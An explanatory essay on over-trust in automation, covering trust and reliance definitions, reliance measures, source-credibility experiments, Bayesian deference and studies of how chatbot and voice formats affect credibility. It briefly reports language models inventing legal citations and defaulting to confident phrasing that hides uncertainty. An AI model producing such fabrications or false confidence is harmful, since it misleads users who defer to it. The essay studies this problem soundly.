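# Why people over-trust automated systems: perceived intelligence, marketing claims and trust in automation

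## What does it mean to over-trust a machine?

Over-trust in automation means expecting a machine or program to do a task better than it does. People who over-trust a system tend to accept its output even when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) mentions a 2023 case in which lawyers submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Looking up a citation is routine legal work and takes a few minutes, so the lawyers could have caught the mistake.

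Engineers and psychologists studied over-trust decades before chatbots, often in cockpits and control rooms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, opens with an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The next example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

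One explanation of such cases is that the machine seems intelligent. According to this explanation, people give more weight to a source that looks knowledgeable or authoritative, and those who trust automation more adopt more of its errors. Companies increase both the apparent intelligence and the trust by the way they name and advertise their systems. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false, and testing them requires distinguishing several things that everyday speech treats as the same.

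### Trust and reliance

Automation here means a machine or program doing all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. It includes AI systems that give advice or answer questions. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system says or does. For example, a pilot's confidence in the autopilot is trust, while leaving it engaged is reliance.

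People who trust a system don't always rely on it. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also matter. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they think little of. A questionnaire about trust therefore measures self-reported trust, which is evidence about an attitude. Experiments have to establish whether it also predicts what people do when the system gives a wrong answer.

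Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Over-trust is poor calibration in which trust exceeds the system's capabilities, and Lee and See call the opposite failing distrust. They also define resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who feels about equally sure of a system that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, whatever their average level of trust. Functional specificity, another of their terms, is how far a person's trust distinguishes between the parts or functions of a system. It seems especially relevant to chatbots, where a single text box gives access to many different abilities. A user may learn from experience that a chatbot summarises documents well and then trust its legal citations too, without any evidence that they are reliable.

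The standard terms for how people behave with automation come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting it, and false alarms are a common cause. If the designers of a warning system ignore how rare the danger is, most of its warnings will be false and operators will learn to disregard them. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever work is left over. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so on their account the operator is often only the last of several people who contributed to an error. Their paper already contains the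 idea that developers' choices shape users' mistakes, though none of its four terms refers to advertising.

Most recent work uses the term "over-reliance" for what Parasuraman and Riley called "misuse". Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is an action, not a feeling. A programmer who accepts insecure code from a chatbot has over-relied on it, regardless of what they would say about AI in a survey. Ibrahim and colleagues also observe that over-reliance is typically unintentional.

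One way people over-trust machines is through automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace their own checking of the evidence. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction or accepts a wrong answer, as the lawyers did, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. The grounding of the Royal Majesty is closer to an omission error, because it did not require anyone on board to follow a wrong instruction. Chatbot experiments deal almost entirely with commission errors, partly because an experimenter can easily plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

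### How researchers measure reliance

Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, hears an adviser say 60, and settles on 55. The person has moved 15 of the 20 coins between the two estimates, so the weight given to the advice is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it fully. The average in such experiments is typically around 0.3. That average can mislead because people often pick one estimate instead of blending the two, and a group in which three people in ten adopt the advice and the rest ignore it also averages 0.3. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess,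 because the formula then divides by zero. It also doesn't measure whether following the advice made the estimate more accurate. Moving from 40 to 55 brings the person much closer to the truth if the jar holds 58 coins, but further from it if the jar holds 42.

For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers calculate the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the person drops their initial answer and takes the machine's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance in nearly the same way, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own choice. Both definitions leave out cases of agreement because it is impossible to tell in those cases whether the person followed the machine or would have given the same answer anyway.

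Over-reliance distinguishes good advice from bad, which the weight of advice and the switch rate do not. Its most common measure is the share of the machine's wrong answers that people accept. If a system gives 20 wrong answers and a participant accepts 14 of them, over-reliance is 70%. Some researchers, as in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), count only cases in which the person was right at first and switched to the wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. This narrower definition makes sense because a person who already held the same wrong belief has not obviously been misled. Still, figures from the two methods are not comparable, and the literature mixes them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged reliance only by whether people's final answers matched the machine's right and wrong answers, and another ten looked at what happened when the person's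 first answer differed from the advice.

In 20 of those 22 experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. This makes the machine's influence easy to measure, but most people ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet. The lawyers did not start with six correct citations and then drop them for the chatbot's, so by the narrow definition they might not count as having over-relied at all. Chatbot answers can also be partly right, or concern matters of taste or personal choice that have no correct answer to check against. Ibrahim and colleagues regard this as a serious difficulty for all the older measures.

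### When accepting every error pays

A high rate of over-reliance does not necessarily indicate harm. Suppose a user working alone answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and an adviser answers 80 correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the questions divide as follows.

| User's own answer | Adviser's answer | Number of questions | Result if the user always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
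| Right | Right | 48 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Wrong |

A user who accepts everything adopts all 20 of the adviser's errors. Over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong advice accepted, is 100%, the worst possible value. The user's score nevertheless rises from 60 to 80, because deferring spoils 12 good answers and repairs 32 bad ones. The general rule appears in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022): as people follow more and more of a system's recommendations, their accuracy converges on the system's own. Whether that is a gain depends on where they began. (The choice of formula matters here too. Raees and Papangelis print a version that divides the number of spoiled answers by the number of disagreements, which for this user comes to 12 out of 44, or 27%. The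 same behaviour scores 100% or 27%.)

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance. The first judges each acceptance by whether that answer turned out to be correct, and the second by whether deferring was sensible given what the person could know at the time. Our user fails the outcome test 20 times but, if nothing in the questions reveals which answers are bad, passes the strategy test every time.

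Guo and colleagues go further and raise a problem for much of the experimental literature. In many experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have listened to it more. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition of over-reliance to the same data, they find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people listened too much. The table shows how the same data can lead to both conclusions. If the user sides with the adviser in three quarters of all disagreements, without being able to tell good advice from bad, the final score is 75, five points lower than if the user had accepted all the advice. But 17 of the 25 remaining errors are wrong answers from the adviser that the user accepted, so by the usual measure over-reliance is 85%.

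Guo and colleagues propose separating how often a person follows the machine from how well the person chooses when to follow it. If the questions contain enough clues to tell who is right, an ideal user would score 92, missing only the eight on which both are wrong. An ideal user obliged to side with the adviser in three quarters of disagreements would score 91. The real user scored 75, which is 17 points below the ideal. One of those points comes from relying on the machine at the wrong rate (reliance loss), and the other 16 come from relying on it on the wrong occasions (discrimination loss). Both losses are expressed in terms of payoff because some errors do more harm than others. If spoiling a right answer does three times the damage that repairing a wrong one prevents, a user who accepts everything is worse off than without the advice, because the harm from 12 spoiled answers (12 × 3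 = 36) exceeds the benefit of 32 repaired ones.

None of this excuses the lawyers, who could have checked the chatbot's answers easily and with almost no risk of error. Over-reliance does the most harm when people could have done better alone or could easily have verified the answer. The rate at which people adopt a machine's errors does not show whether they could have done either.

### From seeming knowledgeable to distorting belief

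The definitions so far don't explain why people trust a system more than it deserves. The psychologist Celeste Kidd and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane offered an influential answer for chatbots in a two-page perspective article, published in *Science* in June 2023. The article combines findings from psychology, most of them older than chatbots, into an argument about how generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) might affect people's beliefs. It reports no new experiment.

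Some researchers start from the claim that people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when they judge the source to be confident and knowledgeable. This tendency starts early. In one experiment the researchers cite, children learned better from a speaker who claimed to know the subject than from one who did not. Other experiments on a source's expertise are also relevant, though the classic ones used human speakers.

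People also readily attribute knowledge and intention to generative models. Kidd and Birhane support this claim with a famous 1944 study in which viewers saw purposes in the movements of simple animated shapes. But a viewer can see a triangle as chasing a circle without thinking the triangle is knowledgeable, so the study does not by itself show perceived intelligence, meaning how knowledgeable and competent users judge a system to be. Their observation about doubt is better support. Human speakers hedge, hesitate and correct themselves, and listeners use these signs, whereas generative models, they wrote, produce fluent and confident answers with no such signals. That was too sweeping, since a chatbot can print the words "I'm not sure". Ibrahim and colleagues write more carefully that current models often default to confident phrasing and cannot express uncertainty reliably.

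Timing also matters, because people ask a chatbot questions when they are uncertain, which is when they are most open to influence. Once they have an answer, right or wrong, they become less curious and no longer weigh later evidence in the same way. A correction therefore reaches them after they have stopped looking for an answer. Each repetition of a false statement also strengthens belief in it, even when it contradicts something the person already knew.

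Kidd and Birhane conclude from these premises that developers' claims about their systems can affect how much faulty outputs distort people's beliefs. If systems that seem more knowledgeable have more influence, a company that exaggerates its model's knowledge also makes the model's mistakes more influential. They think companies have financial and legal reasons to present models as intelligent or even sentient, and they call for independent audits to measure how knowledgeable users think a system is and how much they trust its output.

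The reasoning is plausible, but as an argument about AI it was largely untested when it appeared. It depends on three assumptions. First, sources that seem intelligent or authoritative must influence people more, whether the source is a person or a machine. Second, people who report more trust in automation must adopt more of its errors. The proposed audits depend on this, because they would use ratings of knowledge and trust to estimate in advance how badly a system's mistakes will mislead its users. Third, names and advertising claims must raise perceived intelligence and trust beyond the level that a fluent conversation produces by itself. If ten minutes with a chatbot impress people more than any slogan could, exaggerated claims may be false, and objectionable for that reason, but make little difference to what anyone believes. A claim that raises trust also would not always do damage.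 If people expect too little of a system, it could bring their trust closer to what the system can really do.

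## Why does a source that seems expert change minds more?

Social psychologists were measuring the influence of expert-seeming speakers decades before people could ask chatbots for advice. They use the term source credibility for how expert and how trustworthy an audience judges the source of a message to be. A source can be expert without being trustworthy. A car dealer, for example, may know every fault in a used car but hide them from a buyer. This research on human sources shows fairly clearly that apparent expertise changes minds, which is the first premise of the argument that machines distort beliefs more when they seem intelligent. Whether people are wrong to be swayed by apparent expertise is harder to answer.

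### The same article under two names

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports an experiment on students in a history course at Yale. The students filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. Five days later the senior experimenter, posing as a guest lecturer, gave them booklets of four short articles, each followed by the name of its supposed author or publication. Different students read the same text under different names. Some booklets attributed an article on whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, while others attributed it to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. In the survey, about 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

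The main analysis covered 244 readings by the 61 students who attended throughout. After subtracting those who moved away, students moved towards the article's position in 23.0% of readings when the source was credible and 6.6% when it was not. The gap varied a lot between topics. On submarines, the figures were 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than Fortune magazine. Students learned about 3.3 out of 4 facts whether or not the source was credible, so poorer understanding does not explain why the less credible sources were less persuasive.

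Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the discredited sources had risen by 7.4, so the net changes since the start were 12.3% and 14.0% respectively. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students at first rejected what the discredited sources told them but remembered it, and over time stopped connecting it with its source. Psychologists call this delayed rise in agreement the sleeper effect.

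In later experiments the advantage of a credible source usually shrank without disappearing. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 53 datasets with 4,502 participants, all from studies that had measured attitudes at least twice. Credible sources had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations immediately after the message and 0.21 about two weeks later. An advantage of 0.35 means that the average person who heard the credible source ended up more persuaded than about 64% of those who heard the same message from a discredited one. One of the experiments, which Kelman and Hovland published in 1953, helps to explain the decline. Three weeks after the message, the advantage was 0.75 among people whom the researchers reminded of the speaker and 0.02 among the rest. (Kumkale and colleagues left out studies in which the audience failed to notice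 the intended difference in credibility. Their figures therefore describe what happens once a source has succeeded in seeming credible, which is not something that every impressive title achieves.)

Part of this fading can come from discredited sources becoming more persuasive over time, which makes it less reassuring. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants found product claims less credible when they were labelled as advertising than when they were attributed to brand testing, but the label had much less influence at a later test. Eyewitness memory has a similar weakness. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews half a century of experiments in which people watch a crime or accident, receive misleading details about it, and then often report those details as their own memories, partly because they lose track of where the details came from. People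 take account of the source when its bias is obvious. Dodd and Bradshaw found in 1980 that misleading details about a car accident had much less influence when they came from a plainly partisan source.

Hovland and Weiss acknowledged in a footnote that they had no neutral source for comparison. The students may have believed Oppenheimer more than they would have an unknown author, or they may only have believed Pravda less. Hovland and Weiss favoured the second explanation. The difference matters for over-trust because, if a bad reputation reduces influence but a good one adds none, a company would not make its system more influential by making it look expert.

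Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) concluded in their review, *Advice taking and decision-making*, that people give more weight to advisers who seem expert or sound confident. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of apparent quality in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covered 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Seeming expert raised an adviser's influence by 11 percentage points, about twice as much as seeming inexpert lowered it. Some of that increase may be a response to a real advantage, since the high-quality category included averages of many people's estimates, which tend to be more accurate than one person's. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

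### When the name matters more than the argument

How much a source's expertise matters depends heavily on the audience. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half of the students thought the change might come the following year, and half thought it would come in ten years, after they had left. The recording supposedly presented a report by either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school. Some students heard eight strong arguments, with statistics and other evidence, while others heard eight weak ones, such as that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. The table gives each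 group's average attitude in standardised units, where higher numbers mean more support for the exam.

| When the exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to sit the exam themselves, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 units on average, while an expert source raised it by only 0.1. Among students whom the change would never affect, an expert source raised support by 0.7 and strong arguments by 0.3. In this second group, weak arguments attributed to the Carnegie Commission produced more support than strong ones attributed to the high-school class, though that difference could be due to chance.

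Petty and Cacioppo explained such results with a general theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). Elaboration is their word for careful thought about the arguments. People who are both willing and able to think carefully take the "central route" and judge a case on its merits. Others take the "peripheral route" and rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise. Someone who hears the Treasury Secretary propose a tax reform could work out their own taxes under the new system, or could simply trust the Secretary. Trusting the Secretary takes much less work, and nobody has time to examine every message. The theory also predicts that opinions based on cues will fade sooner and give way more easily to counter-arguments than opinions based on careful thought.

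The two routes can interact, because a source's reputation can affect how good its arguments look. Among the Yale students who had not agreed with an article's position beforehand, 50% thought the facts justified its conclusion when the source was credible, compared with 37% when it was not, even though the facts were the same.

People need ability as well as motivation to examine a message, so the Missouri experiment does not show that they examine whatever matters to them. Petty and Cacioppo note that even a highly motivated person who cannot judge a message may have to rely on the credibility of its source. The results of Kumkale and colleagues are consistent with this. Credibility had its largest immediate effect, 0.75 standard deviations, on people who had no prior attitude to the topic and knew at most a moderate amount about it. Among people without a prior attitude who knew a lot,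 the effect was 0.46. Among those who already had an attitude, it was 0.33 with less knowledge and 0.24 with more, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are rough because the researchers had to infer people's attitudes and knowledge largely from the topic. Still, someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as the people on whom credibility had the most effect, however important the answer may be to them.

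An impressive name also has limits. The Missouri researchers later questioned 18 students who had heard no recording and found an average attitude of −0.18. Only the groups that heard strong arguments for a change due the next year were reliably more favourable than this, so an expert name alone had not clearly won anyone over. Students also judged the author's expertise more by the arguments than by the name. On an 11-point scale, the Carnegie Commission's name raised ratings of how qualified the author was from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised them from 4.9 to 7.6. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and found that highly credible sources generally persuade more, but that credibility becomes a liability under certain conditions.

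### How far should an expert change a belief?

Letting an expert decide may look like a way of avoiding thought, but it is often the most accurate thing a person can do. Probability theory gives a standard for how far it should go. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a probability p of being true, and then hears a source assert it. If the source is right about such claims with probability r, the person's new probability should be

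pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

This formula is an instance of Bayes' rule, and it can be worked out by counting cases. Of 100 claims that each have a 0.3 probability of being true, about 30 are true and 70 are false. A source who is right 90% of the time will endorse 27 of the true claims and, by mistake, 7 of the false ones. Since 27 of the 34 endorsed claims are true, the person should give each of them a probability of 27/34, or 0.79. A source who is right 60% of the time will endorse 18 true claims and 28 false ones, which raises the probability only to 18/46, or 0.39.

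If a person thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, a source's endorsement should lead them to believe it only if the source is more than 70% accurate. If the source is actually 60% accurate but the person thinks it is 90% accurate, that error alone will lead them to believe the claim, even if their reasoning is otherwise perfect. In general, an endorsement makes a claim more likely true than false only if r, the source's accuracy, is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability the person gave the claim before the endorsement.

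Someone with no view either way, for whom p is 0.5, ends up with a belief equal to r, which is how reliable they think the source is. A person who starts at 0.02 moves to 0.16 after hearing the 90% source and 0.03 after hearing the 60% source, and still disbelieves the claim in both cases. This fits the finding that credibility matters less to people with settled attitudes, although an attitude to comprehensive exams is not quite the same as a probability.

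The formula assumes that the source is equally accurate about true and false claims. A car dealer who would praise any car breaks this assumption. The dealer's praise is as likely for a bad car as for a good one, so it should not change the buyer's mind, however much the dealer knows. A source's influence should therefore depend on its honesty as well as its expertise.

Deferring to expertise is therefore reasonable as long as people have roughly the right value of r and vary it from one question to another. Suppose a source is right about 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, and meets equal numbers of each. Someone who correctly learns that the source is right 75% of the time, and applies this figure to every question, will raise their belief in a claim from 0.3 to 0.56 whether the question is easy or hard. Their belief should rise to 0.89 for an easy question and 0.34 for a hard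 one. In Lee and See's terms, this person's trust is well calibrated on average but has poor resolution, so they believe hard claims they ought to doubt.

Sabbagh and Baldwin (2001) found, in a word-learning experiment cited by Kidd and Birhane, that even small children adjust for what a speaker claims to know. This is sensible as long as speakers are honest about the limits of their knowledge. Adults can also take account of whether an adviser's confidence is warranted. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that people rely more on human advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy.

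People can estimate r correctly and still forget the source, which is a separate error. If Pravda's word gave the Yale students no reason to change their minds when they read it, it still gave them none four weeks later.

### Gullible or stubborn?

In most experiments people take too little advice, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they generally overrated their sources. When two people are equally good at a task and make independent estimates, the average of the two will usually be more accurate than either. Each person should therefore move halfway towards the other's estimate, but people typically move only about 30% of the way. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people moved only 48% of the way even when the adviser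 seemed likely to give good advice, although a real expert's estimate would deserve more than half the weight.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier uses evidence of this sort to argue more broadly that people are vigilant, checking messages against what they already believe and considering how competent a source is and what it stands to gain. When they make mistakes, they more often reject good advice than accept bad advice. In terms of the formula, people tend to use a value of r that is too low.

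This is a serious objection to the idea that people are generally gullible, but a weaker one to the idea that seeming expertise increases influence, since a vigilant listener should give more weight to a competent source. The disagreement is about how well people judge competence. The average weight they give to advice does not show how well they do so, because the same weight may be too small for one adviser and too large for another.

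Suppose a person's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 units, and the adviser's errors are independent of the person's. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice is the square of the person's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of the person's and the adviser's typical errors. The last column shows the result of giving the advice a weight of 0.48, the average for advisers who seem good.

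| Adviser's typical error | Best weight for the advice | Person's error at the best weight | Person's error at a weight of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 8.9 | 10.9 |

If the adviser is a real expert, whose typical error is 5, the person gives the advice too little weight but still gains a lot. If the adviser only looks like an expert and has a typical error of 20, the same person ends up with an error of 10.9, which is worse than ignoring the advice. An experimenter who looked only at the weight of 0.48 would say the person discounted the advice in both cases. Bailey and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that people lose the benefit of averaging when they mistake good advice for bad and when they give too much weight to inaccurate advice that seems good.

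To discount advice, people also need a view of their own to favour, and those who turn to a source often have none. Bailey and colleagues cite evidence that people take more advice when they know little about a subject or find a decision difficult. This suggests that the 30% average understates how much advice influences those who most need it.

The weight of advice, which is based on changed answers, also misses some of the effects of advice. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* notes that when a good adviser largely agrees with someone, the person's estimate hardly changes but their confidence can. For example, under the Bayesian formula, a person who thinks a claim is 70% likely, and then hears a source they consider 90% accurate confirm it, should become 95% sure. If the source is really only 60% accurate, the right figure is 78%. The person gives the same answer as before, so the measure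 would record no influence, yet they now have much less reason to check.

Vigilance probably works best when people already know something about the subject. In the experiments in *Whom to trust?*, participants judged a source's credibility by comparing what it told them with the correct answers they remembered, and they borrowed its answers accordingly. Jones and colleagues likewise note that people sometimes detect a poor human adviser without being told the right answers, for example when the adviser's guesses are much less accurate than their own. Someone who knows nothing about the subject has no better guess to compare with the advice.

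## What makes a machine seem intelligent and knowledgeable?

People who can't check a machine's answers have to judge it by cues, such as how it sounds, how long its answers are, or the fact that it is a machine. Many cues make a machine seem more knowledgeable, but only some are closely related to how often it is right.

The best-known measure of perceived intelligence in robots is part of the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. People rate the robot from 1 to 5 on five scales: incompetent to competent, ignorant to knowledgeable, irresponsible to responsible, unintelligent to intelligent, and foolish to sensible. The score is the average of the five ratings. A robot rated 5 for knowledge and 3 on the other scales scores 3.4, the same as one rated 5 for responsibility and 3 on the others, although only the first seems unusually knowledgeable.

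Researchers have adapted these scales to language models. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026), 19 people talked to robots running three different models and rated each one's intelligence, understanding and humour, among other qualities. An earlier pilot with 15 people suggested that a smaller model could seem at least as intelligent as a larger one if it replied faster or was better company. This is weak evidence, because the pilot was small and only the smaller model had been trained to follow instructions. Ratings of different qualities also affect one another. Participants in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found a more competent chatbot warmer and more empathetic too.

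Other researchers ask people how likely a particular answer is to be right. This is more relevant to over-reliance, since a person can think highly of a system and still doubt one of its answers.

### Seeing a mind in simple things

In the 1944 study that Kidd and Birhane cited, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. They asked 34 of the students simply to describe the film, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, who chased, fought and hid.

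Conversation also makes a machine seem intelligent, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found with ELIZA, a program he published in 1966. ELIZA searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, and fitted the pieces into a stored template, changing "my" to "your". If a user typed that they were unhappy, the program could ask how long they had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

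ELIZA, often cited as proof that people overrate talking machines, seemed more understanding than knowledgeable. Weizenbaum gave its most famous script the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly appear to know almost nothing about the world. Users therefore had no reason to rely on ELIZA for facts.

In one experiment described in Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon's *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it higher when that same computer asked for the ratings than when they answered on a different computer or on paper, much as people are more polite when they evaluate someone to their face. The participants were experienced computer users and denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. Nass and Moon concluded that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without believing that computers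 are people. People may therefore rate a chatbot higher if the chatbot itself asks for the rating.

Human features can also make a machine seem more capable. Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or the same self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People placed the most trust in the car with human features to drive competently, although it drove no better than the other self-driving car. The experiment doesn't show which of the three features mattered. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested two cues separately in language models. Adding speech to text made a system seem more human and its information more accurate, but using the word "I" raised accuracy ratings in only one context.

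A machine can also seem knowledgeable without seeming human. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people used a chatbot that displayed its "thinking" in the style of an expert. They called it competent and logical, and many compared it to a textbook or a search engine. One participant found it more credible because it didn't flatter.

### The advantage of being a machine

In 2008, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and objective than people. When something on the screen shows that the source is a machine, people who hold this belief apply it to whatever the machine tells them. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) summarise the idea as the assumption that a computer has no emotions, biases or hidden intentions.

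The heuristic does not necessarily help a machine at every task. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a study in which readers found AI-written answers about mental health more authentic than human ones, until they learned that an AI had written them. Objectivity is more easily seen as an advantage in arithmetic than in consoling someone. A related belief, called the perfect automation schema, is that automation hardly ever makes mistakes.

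The rule makes sense for the machines most people learned it from, such as pocket calculators, which are impartial and almost never wrong. Applying it to a chatbot is riskier, because a language model produces its answers differently and can present an invented fact in the same tone as a real one.

### The same words as a page, a chat and a voice

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people that tested how much the form of an answer matters when its content is held fixed. Participants received short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as how many people died on the Titanic. Some read them on a Wikipedia page, others watched a video of ChatGPT typing them out, and others watched a video of Amazon's Alexa speaking them. Half of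 the answers were accurate. The rest contained errors, some of which required no knowledge to spot, such as advice to make loud noises on meeting a wolf so that it wouldn't notice you.

Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. In both experiments, they found the voice assistant's answers more credible than the same words on the encyclopedia page. They also rated the two conversational formats together as more credible than the encyclopedia. Format explained about 11% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain in the first experiment (556 participants) and 3% in the second (666 participants). Removing the brand names for half of the participants in the second experiment made no detectable difference.

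The format also affected how well people told accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The gap between their ratings of the two was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia in both experiments. It was reliably smaller for the chatbot only in the second experiment, so the evidence is weaker for typed chat than for speech.

When asked which application they generally trusted most, people chose encyclopedias, yet they found the encyclopedia's answers less credible than the voice assistant's. The applications' reputations therefore don't explain these results, and someone who says they distrust chatbots may still believe what a chatbot tells them.

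The conversational formats may have done better because they seemed more intelligent. Anderl and colleagues asked people to rate, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being and how easy the information was to understand.

| Format | Felt like an intelligent being (first / second experiment) | Easy to understand (first / second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
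| Encyclopedia page | 2.5 / 2.6 | 6.0 / 5.9 |
| Chatbot | 3.7 / 3.5 | 6.0 / 5.8 |
| Voice assistant | 3.4 / 3.3 | 5.6 / 5.5 |

The conversational formats felt more like an intelligent being, and people who felt this more strongly also found the answers more credible. But this is only a correlation, and the formats' credibility advantage hardly shrank when the researchers accounted for these feelings. They suggest that a positive effect of seeming intelligent may have been cancelled out by a negative effect of being harder to follow. The formats also ranked differently on intelligence and credibility. The chatbot seemed slightly more intelligent than the voice assistant, though the difference could be due to chance, while the voice assistant was clearly more credible in the first experiment.

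A simpler explanation is that people spot errors more easily in writing. Utz, one of the experimenters, has pointed out that people can reread text to find inconsistencies, whereas they hear speech only once. This explanation fits the results for the voice assistant well. It fits the chatbot less well because the chatbot's answers were also written, although they were typed out in a video, which set the reader's pace.

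In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment, all 405 participants saw still images that they could reread. They rated two true and two false health claims presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The format made no difference for the true claims, which averaged between 3.1 and 3.2 out of 5. The false claims, one of which promoted drinking urine, averaged 2.2 as an article, 2.6 as a chat and 2.8 on the forum. Differences in the ability to reread can't explain this pattern, and neither can the intelligence of machines, since the human forum was rated highest. The formats also differed in more than their conversational style, because the forum posts carried a username that suggested medical expertise and the article had a photograph.

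The results also help explain an earlier experiment that seems to contradict Anderl and colleagues. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 people short texts on a ChatGPT screen, a Wikipedia page or a plain background, and found no difference in how competent or trustworthy the texts seemed. But the images were static and the texts had no major errors. If a conversational format mainly makes people more lenient towards errors, an experiment using texts without major errors would be expected to find no difference. On this reading, a chat window adds little to a machine's prestige but makes people judge its errors less harshly, which is arguably worse.

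All of these participants only watched or read, whereas real users ask their own questions and can argue with the answers. Jones and colleagues found that a live conversation with a model changed far more minds than a one-line hint giving the same answer.

### Long and confident answers

Huschens and colleagues found that wording affected how readers judged a text. Readers thought ChatGPT's texts were clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, and read them slightly faster, but did not think they were more competent. An answer's length and how confident it sounds more directly affect whether people think it is right.

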